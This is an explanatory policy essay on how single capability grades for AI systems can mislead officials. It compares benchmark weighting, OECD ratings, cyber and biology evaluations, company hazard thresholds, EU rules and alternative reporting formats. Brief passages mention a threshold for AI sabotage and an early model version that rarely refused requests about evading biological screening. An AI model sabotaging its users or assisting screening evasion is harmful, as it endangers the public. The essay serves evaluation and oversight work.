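Here eᵢ is the system's error rate on task i, wᵢ is the task's share of the organisation's work and bᵢ is its share of the benchmark. Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of task A and 20% of task B, and the benchmark gives them equal weight.

| Who is using it | Share of task A | Share of task B | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 50% | 50% | 11% |
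| Office 1 | 20% | 80% | 16.4% |
| Office 2 | 80% | 20% | 5.6% |

If Office 1 accepts up to 12% errors and relies on the benchmark, it will buy a system that makes too many. If Office 2 accepts up to 8% and relies on the same benchmark, it will reject a system that is good enough. The published figure is accurate in both cases, and a larger benchmark with the same balance of tasks wouldn't help either office.

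Even in Office 2, most errors would come from task B. In 1,000 pieces of work, the office would find 16 errors on task A and 40 on task B. If A is drafting routine letters and B is deciding who gets a disability payment, the low overall error rate is a poor measure of the harm. An official concerned with risk should weight each error by the harm it does, which can reverse how the two offices compare with the benchmark.

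Gans uses the model to ask when an organisation should study its own mix of tasks before it commits to a system. In this example, an office with a 12% limit should reject the system if task B makes up more than about 56% of its work. An office that already knows B is less than half of its work doesn't need to measure the share exactly, but one that is unsure whether the share is 40% or 70% could avoid a serious mistake by measuring it.

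In the same model, if the developer halves the error rate on task B, the overall error rate falls by 5 points on the benchmark, 8 points at Office 1 and 2 points at Office 2. A public score would therefore understate the value of the improvement to Office 1, which needs it most.

His earlier paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a reason why users might meet a system's weak spots more often than they expect. It compares the system to a bridge, with pylons where its knowledge is solid and planks that sag between them. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans. Weighted by distance walked, the average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If spans of more than 6 metres are unsafe, an inspector who uses the simple average will approve the bridge, even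 though the average weighted by distance is over the limit.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes every part of the bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the 4-metre spans. In the full model, where pylons stand at random points, the span a walker is on is on average twice as long as the mean span, however many pylons there are. Failures can therefore keep surprising people even as benchmark scores improve.

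A poor overall grade can also lead to underuse, as the bridge analogy shows. People who can't see the pylons should stay off a bridge that is unsafe on average, but if they could see them, they could cross only the short spans and get some benefit from almost any bridge.

The bridge argument assumes that users' questions are spread evenly along the bridge. Developers have good reason to put more pylons where users ask the most questions, in which case a typical user could have a better experience than the average span suggests. Gans's later model is more useful because it allows an average to mislead in either direction. Both papers are theoretical, so they show how a benchmark can mislead officials but not how often it does.

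### A low rating and two gold medals

The OECD rated language models at level 1 for problem solving as of November 2024. This rating is a good test of whether a single grade leads officials to underrate risk, because events followed it so quickly. The OECD's experts considered the models too brittle because they made things up, and thought the preview of OpenAI's o1 still had this problem. When the OECD published the ratings on 3 June 2025, *From PISA to AI* concluded that "AI is still well behind humans across all scales".

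Less than seven weeks later, language models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 of 42 points. The contest's coordinators graded its proofs. About 8% of the human contestants, who are the best in their countries, win gold.

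The model read the official questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems needed two to three days of computing. According to a statement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the company's model also worked in ordinary language, under the same time limits as contestants and without tools or internet access.

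The medals are compatible with the rating because of how the scale defines its levels. At level 1, a system solves problems already stated in exact terms, such as equations or logical constraints. At level 2, the problems are stated in the usual concepts of a profession, and at level 3, in everyday language. At level 4, the system deals with everyday situations that require common sense and some knowledge of people. The OECD explains that most of the remaining challenges lie in professional knowledge and in turning a messy situation into a solvable problem.

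A system therefore climbs the scale mainly by handling messier problems, even if they are no harder. An olympiad question is extremely hard but very tidy, so a model could win a gold medal and remain near the bottom of the scale. Similarly, the OECD rates older programs at level 2 even though it says they are superhuman at planning deliveries and checking designs for errors.

The rating may have been fair by its own definition, but an official who saw a 1 for problem solving would naturally have concluded that language models couldn't solve hard problems. That conclusion was badly wrong by July 2025. Part of the error comes from what the scale measures and part from the eight months of progress after the date of the ratings. Nobody can separate these two causes until the OECD rates the newer models.

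An official could also have made the opposite mistake by treating the gold medals as evidence of all-round ability. Google DeepMind had trained its model further on mathematical reasoning and given it a collection of good solutions and some general tips for olympiad problems. Wei said OpenAI's result did not come from a narrow method designed for the task, although Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that the team had bet on using olympiad problems to train a model that could think for hours. In the same year, the best model on ClockBench read only 13% of the clocks.

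A low rating can also affect decisions unrelated to mathematics. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which looks five to ten years ahead, relies on the same scales. If it starts from the 2025 ratings, jobs that depend on problem solving will look less exposed to AI than they are. A ministry using the index could not easily notice the error, because the problem-solving rating is only one of nine numbers behind it.

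### Cyber skills and a restricted model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. Nolan (2026) reports that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access so that they could repair their software before criminals had equally good tools. Anthropic's project page (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners.

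The restriction on Mythos was about one skill, finding flaws in software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, describes Mythos as a general-purpose model similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. But Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Someone grading both models on a five-step scale of general ability might well have given them the same level.

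It is hard to find an overall score that could have alerted officials to Mythos. Epoch AI couldn't include Mythos in its general index before the announcement because outsiders hadn't tested it. Afterwards, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared it with other models on that index. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam found that Mythos was well above the trend for Anthropic's models but not above the trend for all companies, because Claude had moved from some way behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the comparison is meaningful. If Naam is right, an official watching the general index would have seen an ordinary step forward.

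Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits, into an index for that field alone. On this index, by contrast, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Seven months is a long time for a bank or an electricity company that needs to find and replace weak software.

Other tests make the jump look smaller. *How good is Mythos?* cites CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5, which the public could use, scored 81.8%. Mythos performed almost exactly as the earlier trend predicted on both CyberGym and a test by Microsoft. Either CyberGym fails to measure what made Mythos unusual, or the public already had access to something nearly as capable. An official would need to know which is true, but couldn't tell from a general grade or a single cyber benchmark.

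Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had seen progress in cyber skills speed up before the announcement. It measures the length of cyber task that models can complete alone. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

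So measurements of the particular skill gave some warning, though they underestimated the next models. The general index could still have been useful as a reason to test. Models that are better overall tend to be better at most things, so a new record on the index is a sensible time to test for dangerous skills. But no value on the index marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. An official can learn from it that a model is slightly ahead of its rivals, but not that the model can now break into a browser.

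The risk also depends on who can use the model and with what safeguards. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer of the automatic filters that block risky requests. The same model can therefore have different safeguards for different customers, which a single grade for the model would not reflect.

### Biology tests and a laboratory trial

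Biology offers the best evidence of the opposite error, because researchers have compared high test scores with what people can do in a laboratory. The scientific axis on which the best models beat committees of experts includes tests of hazardous biology. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) tested practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. From these scores, an official could easily have concluded that anyone with a chatbot had an expert virologist to help them.

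*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) tested whether this was true. Its lead author, Hong, is not the researcher who graded Epoch AI's office tasks. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. They then attempted a series of real laboratory tasks that together represent a common way of working with viruses.

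Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. This difference is much too small to be statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. None of these differences was significant either.

The trial is strong evidence against a dramatic effect, such as AI turning most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence against a smaller one. So few people finished that the AI group would have needed about 13 successes, well over twice the number in the other group, for a significant result. A tool that doubled the success rate could easily have gone undetected. After combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from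 0.74 to 2.62.

The gap between the test and the laboratory exists because a model can explain how to keep cells alive, but the novice has to do it, notice when the cells look wrong, and describe the problem well enough for the model to help. Both the model and the novice were weak at the physical work, so neither could make up for the other. In a cyberattack, the model can write and run the code itself, so its user may need very little skill. A model with the same level of knowledge in both fields can therefore pose quite different levels of risk in each.

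An official who treated the trial as a lasting guarantee could now underrate the danger, even after overrating it in 2025 because of a test score. The models used in the trial were about a year and a half old by December 2026, and much better ones have replaced them. The trial also tested novices, and a trained biologist who lacked only one piece of specialist knowledge might gain far more.

### How people read summary grades

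These cases show how an official could go wrong, but not how officials actually read AI grades. There appears to be no published experiment in which officials saw a grade for an AI system and then said what they thought the system could do. Morris and colleagues' warning about overtrust is a reasonable prediction rather than a measured result. The consultants in the 2023 experiment did misjudge what GPT-4 could do, but they had used it themselves and had not relied on a grade.

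The use of older AI statistics offers a little evidence. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues estimated what share of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with. Researchers and policymakers still use those scores to discuss the future of work, often without the limits of time and place originally attached to them. This suggests that people tend to repeat numbers without their caveats, though it doesn't show how they interpret those numbers.

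Better evidence comes from other fields with simple grades. The best-known example is probably the Saffir–Simpson scale, which puts hurricanes in categories from 1 to 5 by wind speed alone. Rappaport (2014), in *Fatalities in the United States from Atlantic Tropical Cyclones*, found that water, which the scale does not measure, caused roughly nine in ten of the direct deaths from these storms from 1963 to 2012. About half of all these deaths came from storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore. Hurricane Florence had weakened to category 1 when it reached North Carolina in 2018, but its rain caused catastrophic floods.

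*The Dynamics of Hurricane Risk Perception* (Meyer, Baker and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of coastal residents taken as hurricanes Isaac and Sandy approached in 2012. The residents overestimated the chance that hurricane-force winds would hit their homes, and they thought wind was a greater threat than water. Many had prepared for a short spell of wind but not for a serious flood. One would expect this if people took the storm's category as a measure of the whole danger. But the survey can't prove that the category was the cause, because people may find wind easier to imagine for other reasons.

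Government departments and companies often use risk matrices, which are grids with likelihood along one axis and severity along the other. The colour of the cell a risk falls into is its grade. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that these grids can give a higher grade to a smaller risk. For example, in a two-by-two grid with each axis divided at its halfway point, a risk with a 49% chance of causing 49 units of damage is low in both likelihood and severity, so it is graded green. A risk with a 90% chance of causing 10 units is high in likelihood, so it is graded yellow. The expected damage is about 24 units for the green risk and 9 for the yellow one.

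Cox found that the problem is worst when the severe risks are the unlikely ones, and that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many disasters are both severe and unlikely, including most of those people fear from AI. But Cox's result is mathematical and doesn't measure how people read a matrix.

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2022), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested how well people understood risks presented in several designs of matrix and in plain text, using two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. The matrices did not always help people understand the risks better than the text did. When each step up the scale meant a much bigger increase than the one before, people understood the matrix better if the labels made this clear. An official reading a five-step AI scale has the same difficulty, because the numbers 2 and 3 don't show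 how far apart those levels are.

Nursing home ratings show how strongly people can respond to a summary. The American government had published detailed information about nursing homes for years before it added an overall rating of one to five stars in December 2008. Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016), in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings*, found that after the change, one-star homes typically lost about 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6%. Much of the information behind the stars was already public, so the summary itself seems to have changed people's choices.

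The stars may have helped families choose better homes by saving them from comparing dozens of figures, and supporters of a single AI grade could fairly cite the study as evidence. But when people respond strongly to a rating, any fault in it does more harm. For several years, the homes themselves reported some of the staffing and quality figures behind their stars, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

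Judging by evidence from other fields, officials are likely to act on a single AI grade and quite likely to neglect whatever it leaves out. That evidence is a poor guide to how large their errors will be. The people studied were mostly members of the public, while officials usually have advisers and time to ask questions. AI may also be a harder case than hurricanes, because the skills of a level 3 AI system can change with each release, while the winds of a category 3 hurricane are roughly the same from decade to decade. People may also judge an AI system as though it were a person, out of lifelong habit, which they don't do with storms.

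### An experiment with officials

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by showing officials the grades of AI systems, asking how they expect each system to perform on tests, and comparing their answers with the results. The participants should be regulators, school administrators, staff who buy software for public bodies, and others who make decisions about AI systems. The systems should be real but unnamed, and each should have taken a large set of tests whose results the participants can't see.

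The researchers would choose systems in sets of three with the same overall grade. In each set, one system would have fairly even capabilities, one would have a dangerously strong capability, and one would have a serious weakness in ordinary work. The researchers would randomly assign each official to see only the grades, only the capability profiles, or both. Morris and colleagues admit that a profile might confuse some readers, so the researchers shouldn't assume that more information is better.

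Each official would estimate how likely each system was to succeed at ten tasks. Some tasks would test the systems' strengths, such as exploiting a flaw in a browser, and others their weaknesses, such as reading a diagram. The official would also decide whether to approve each system, restrict it or ask for more tests. Subtracting the measured success rate from the estimate would give the size and direction of each error. For example, a 30% estimate for a task the system completes 80% of the time would be an error of −50 points.

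If readers assume that every ability is close to the grade, those who see only the grade will underestimate the system's strongest abilities and overestimate its weakest. If their errors run in only one direction, that would mean one side of the dispute is mostly right. If the estimates are equally poor in all three groups, changing the format of the grade would do little good, and officials would need training or better advice instead.

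Another group of officials could read the same grades labelled as results for human job applicants. If experience of other people misleads officials, their estimates should be much the same for applicants and AI systems. If officials already expect AI to be uneven, they should give a wider range of estimates for the AI systems than for the applicants.

The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If each official made one decision, it would need nearly 400 officials per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct decisions from 50% to 60%. If each official judged 12 systems, about 100 per group would be enough, assuming that one person's decisions are only moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2).

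Researchers would have to define the correct decisions in advance, and also how bad it is to approve a dangerous system compared with rejecting a useful one. Otherwise, after seeing the results, each side could choose the weighting that favoured its view. Repeating part of the experiment with officials in their usual teams would also help, because a cautious adviser might catch errors that an official would make alone.

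## What officials could be given in place of one grade

Until someone runs an experiment like that, assessors have to choose a format by what an official can learn from it, what it leaves out and what it costs. The table compares five alternatives to a single grade.

| Format | What an official learns | What stays hidden | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index with an error range and named exceptions | Roughly how the system ranks, and where its rank is misleading | Weaknesses that all systems share | Low, if test results already exist |
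| A floor and a peak | How far apart its worst and best abilities are | Everything in between | Low to moderate |
| A profile of about ten abilities | Its pattern of strengths and weaknesses | Gaps within each ability, and skills not on the list | High, because each ability needs tests and a human baseline |
| Thresholds for named hazards | Whether it has a particular dangerous skill | Hazards nobody listed, and how useful it is | High, because experts must test each hazard |
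| A forecast for a stated task | How often it will do that task properly | How it will do on any other task | A new trial for each task |

### Small additions to a single number

An index with exceptions takes the least work of these to produce. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index already predicts a score for each model on each benchmark, so an assessor only has to look for large errors. For example, it predicted that GPT-5 would score 86% on the imaginary hard benchmark. If GPT-5 scored 55% instead, the assessor would print that benchmark's subject beside the index. A rule fixed in advance, such as naming every error of more than 15 points, would stop developers from choosing which exceptions to mention. But the list would omit any weakness that all models share, such as misreading clocks, because the formula would rate a clock-reading test as hard.

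An official given each system's lowest and highest scores could tell systems U and E apart, even though they have the same average. U would get 15 and 95, and E would get 75 and 75. The official also needs to know which abilities those scores measure, since a lowest score of 15 in reading diagrams matters to different people than a lowest score of 15 in arithmetic.

Measurement error makes the gap between floor and peak look bigger than it is, because the lowest score is often partly bad luck and the highest partly good luck. If a system were equally good at ten abilities and each score had a standard error of 3 points, its floor and peak would still be about 9 points apart on average. With 20 abilities, the gap would be about 11 points. Adding a test can widen the gap but never narrow it, so the gaps of two systems are comparable only if the systems took the same tests.

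### Company thresholds: one per hazard

Anthropic began with something close to a single level for each model. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company's first safety policy in 2023 defined AI Safety Levels, which paired levels of capability with the protections each one required. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

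In October 2024 the company stopped using "AI Safety Level" to describe models and kept the term only for sets of safeguards, so that it could match safeguards to specific capabilities. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is useful evidence about grades because the company had tried to use them.

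The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four separate thresholds:

- The AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- It can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that sabotage by the AI could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely.
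- It can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, which Anthropic currently tests only for AI research.

None of the four is about breaking into computers, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview three months earlier because of its skill at doing so. The policy lets the company act even when a model has crossed no threshold, but an official who relied only on the list would have had no warning about Mythos.

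OpenAI also rates a model separately for each hazard, and its two main thresholds are High and Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical rating, for GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity skills. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement separately.

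Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise sets "critical capability levels" separately for each hazard. Morris and colleagues, who work there, describe all three companies' frameworks as ways to look for peaks in particular dangerous skills. None of the three companies gives a model one overall level.

Overall summaries still appear in other forms, however. The guide to OpenAI's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" alongside the sections on hazards. Anthropic's policy requires its regular risk reports to include an overall assessment of risk and a judgement on whether the benefits justify it. In these reports, people combine the findings by argument rather than by formula.

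Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can also require judgement. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". An official who reads only "not crossed" can't tell a close decision from an easy one, so assessors should also report how confident they are.

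Testing even one hazard takes time. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It tested several versions with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, without OpenAI's separate biology filters, that rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout. A capability grade would have missed this problem because it doesn't measure whether a model refuses requests.

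### The EU's computing threshold

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, uses a single number to decide which general-purpose models need extra scrutiny. The law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

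A developer can calculate how much computing a model's training will use before anyone has tested the model, or even before training starts. But this number doesn't show what the model does well. Two developers could use the same amount of computing, one to train a model that is best at biology and the other to train one that is best at writing software. A threshold based on training also excludes the computing a model uses after release, when it reasons at length before answering.

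The law therefore allows exceptions in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is unusual and poses no systemic risk, though the European Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider criteria including the model's size and training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, and how many people and businesses use it. The law doesn't give these criteria fixed weights.

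The outcome is still yes or no, but "yes" means that the developer has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It does not ban the model. A crude number is easier to defend for this purpose than as a verdict on safety, because a developer whose model is above the threshold but doesn't need these rules can ask for an exception, and the Commission can add a model that needs them but falls below it.

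### How nine OECD scales became one gap

*The OECD AI exposure measure* combines the gaps between AI and an occupation's requirements in nine abilities into a single total. That total depends on whether a surplus in one ability can offset a shortfall in another. Suppose a job needs level 4 for social interaction and level 2 for language, while AI has level 2 and level 3 and exactly matches the other seven requirements. The total gap is 2 if only shortfalls count, but 1 if surpluses offset them. With another one-level surplus, offsetting would reduce the total to 0, even though AI would still be two levels short in social interaction.

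Even a total that counts only shortfalls doesn't show which ability is missing. Food preparation and serving has one of the lowest totals, according to Digital Watch, yet the OECD gave AI only level 2 for handling objects. The total may be low because these jobs require little of most of the nine abilities, so most of the gaps are small. But a robot that can't handle a wet plate in a busy kitchen can't do the job, however small the other gaps are.

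How uneven an AI system's abilities are could also affect workers. Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven AI is more likely to work alongside people, who can cover its weaknesses. More even AI might have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper than people, and then replace many of them quickly. This is only a hypothesis, but a ministry would need more than the total gap to investigate it.

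The OECD says its measure doesn't predict automation or job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether employers adopt the technology. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* nevertheless told readers that the analysis had identified the workers facing "the most immediate displacement risk" and that the gap for office and administrative workers had "effectively closed". One trade-press article can't show how most readers understood the index, but it is an example of how press coverage can drop a caveat.

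The ministry might have focused on different workers if it had used another index. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, reports that exposure indices vary widely with the method. Older ones pointed to lower-paid people in routine jobs, while newer ones based on AI's capabilities point more to analytical, administrative and managerial work. The OECD could reduce the problem with little extra work by printing the nine gaps next to each total, since it already needs them to calculate the total.

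### Matching a profile to a task

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) also merge a profile into one number, but they calculate a separate number for each kind of work.

The researchers collected 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks. Two AI models then rated how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, much as ADeLe does with its own scales. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the models' ratings barely agreed, and merged the other 16 into eight because many questions demanded several of them together. They then estimated the eight abilities of six AI systems from the questions each system got right.

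To find out what work requires, they surveyed 410 employees in six broad types of job. Each employee chose the five most important of 18 activities, such as checking or analysing data. For each activity, the employee imagined building a "robot helper" and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. The researchers turned the points into weights and calculated how well each system suits each activity:

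suitability = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here c is the system's level on an ability, measured on a logarithmic scale, and w is that ability's share of the points. The six systems averaged 5.59 for factual knowledge, 4.02 for language and 1.99 for planning actions. An activity weighted 50% on knowledge, 30% on language and 20% on planning would score 4.4. Swapping the weights for knowledge and planning would lower the score to 3.3.

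Prunty and colleagues checked the method on 20 simulated systems whose true abilities they had chosen. It ranked the systems by suitability in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But they used the same model of how abilities combine to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so the check shows only that the calculation works if that model is right. It does not show whether a higher score means better results in a real office. The researchers recommend using the scores to decide what to try in a pilot, and warn that the scores are not probabilities of success.

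Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable of the six systems for all 18 activities, largely because employees wanted similar abilities for nearly everything. An employer could have picked the same system by comparing average ability instead of profiles. The method was more useful for deciding which work to give to AI, and research, administration and data analysis looked the most promising. At one company, where 35 employees answered, most of the systems were poorly suited to problem solving and computer use, even though both were important activities there.

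The survey measured how important an ability is to a job, but not how much of it the job requires. Language may be essential to a receptionist who needs only simple sentences, while a treaty lawyer needs far more of it. The benchmarks were also mostly text, and the researchers tested the models without the memory and planning tools that many products include. The three abilities with the lowest average scores (planning actions, practical reasoning and keeping track of objects) were the hardest to separate from other abilities, so an official should be careful about treating them as three distinct weaknesses.

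The survey takes only about half an hour per employee. A new model needs new tests, but employees don't have to retake the survey unless their work changes.

### The case against detail

Morris and colleagues point out that a profile with too few abilities would hide important peaks and one with too many would be unwieldy. Even ten can be confusing, since comparing five systems means reading 50 scores, and some of the differences will be noise. If two systems are identical and an assessor applies the usual 5% test to each of ten independent abilities, there is a 40% chance that at least one difference will wrongly look real.

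A profile also gives salespeople more scores to quote. Two equally good systems would each lead on about five of the ten abilities, so both companies could truthfully advertise a lead. The chance that one of them led on all ten would be one in 512. A single index makes this harder, although a company can still choose which index to mention. Public buyers could ask for a system's lowest score whenever a seller quotes its highest.

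Collecting human baselines would also take a lot of work. At one minute per question, one person would need about eight working weeks to answer everything in Prunty and colleagues' collection. Each volunteer could do only a small part of it, so researchers would need many volunteers, and they would need experts for skills such as cybersecurity.

Someone also has to make a final decision. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Decisions of this kind draw on much longer documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has more than 60 pages on a single threat, but summarizes all its findings in about four.

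One disadvantage of giving officials a profile instead of a single grade is that they may merge the scores in their heads, by a rule that nobody can check. But many decisions come with conditions, and separate scores help officials set them. For example, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and a hospital can approve a system for writing letters but not for reading scans.

Nobody appears to have tested whether people make better decisions about AI with several scores than with one, but researchers have tested something similar with food labels. In *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (2018), Egnell and colleagues had about 12,000 people in 12 countries rank foods by nutritional quality before and after seeing one of five labels. Nutri-Score, a single grade from A to E, improved the rankings most, followed by a label with separate colours for fat,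 saturated fat, sugar and salt.

This is good evidence that a single grade can help people choose, though some of the researchers had helped develop Nutri-Score. The test also suited a single grade, because people had to judge each food's overall quality. Someone on a low-salt diet would have needed the colour for salt. An official comparing general-purpose chatbots is much like an ordinary shopper, but an official worried about cyberattacks is more like the person avoiding salt.

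### One invented system in six formats

Suppose a benefits agency is considering using an AI system called Larch to write letters from typed records and to copy details from scanned claim forms into a database. Larch is excellent with text, poor with images and unusually good at finding flaws in software.

| Format | What the official sees | What a busy reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One grade | Level 4 out of 5 | It's a good system, so we can use it for both jobs. |
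| Index with exceptions | 158 (range 155 to 161), where GPT-5 scores 150. Much weaker than predicted on images and much stronger at finding software flaws. | It's a strong system, but we should keep it away from the scans and call the security team. |
| Floor and peak | Better than 12% of adults at visual perception and 99% at general knowledge | We can use it for text but not for images. |
| Profile | Share of adults it beats: knowledge 99%, mathematics 98%, language 96%, reasoning 93%, learning 75%, memory 70%, planning 62%, social understanding 58%, knowing its own limits 35%, visual perception 12% | It's cleverer than most of our staff, so it can probably handle forms. |
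| Hazard thresholds | Biology: not crossed. Cybersecurity: crossed. AI research: not crossed. | It's dangerous, so we shouldn't buy it yet. |
| Forecast from a trial | Letters: 97 of 100 correct (likely range 91% to 99%). Scanned forms: 81 of 100 (72% to 88%). Agency staff: 96 of 100 on each. | We can use it for letters but not for forms. |

The single grade leads to the wrong decision about the forms. The profile does too if the reader stops after the four scores above 90% and misses the 12% for visual perception, which is the score that matters for the forms. Even a reader who notices it would learn nothing about the system's skill with software flaws, which isn't one of the ten abilities.

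The forecast is the most direct answer to the agency's question, but it contains no warning that someone with access to Larch might use it to break into the claims database. The hazard thresholds include that warning but don't help the agency choose between letters and forms. The index with exceptions covers both problems, but only because the assessor tested images and software flaws and compared each result with the prediction.

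To produce the forecast, the agency had to check 200 pieces of Larch's work and 200 by its own staff. If it later wanted Larch to summarise phone calls, it would need another trial.
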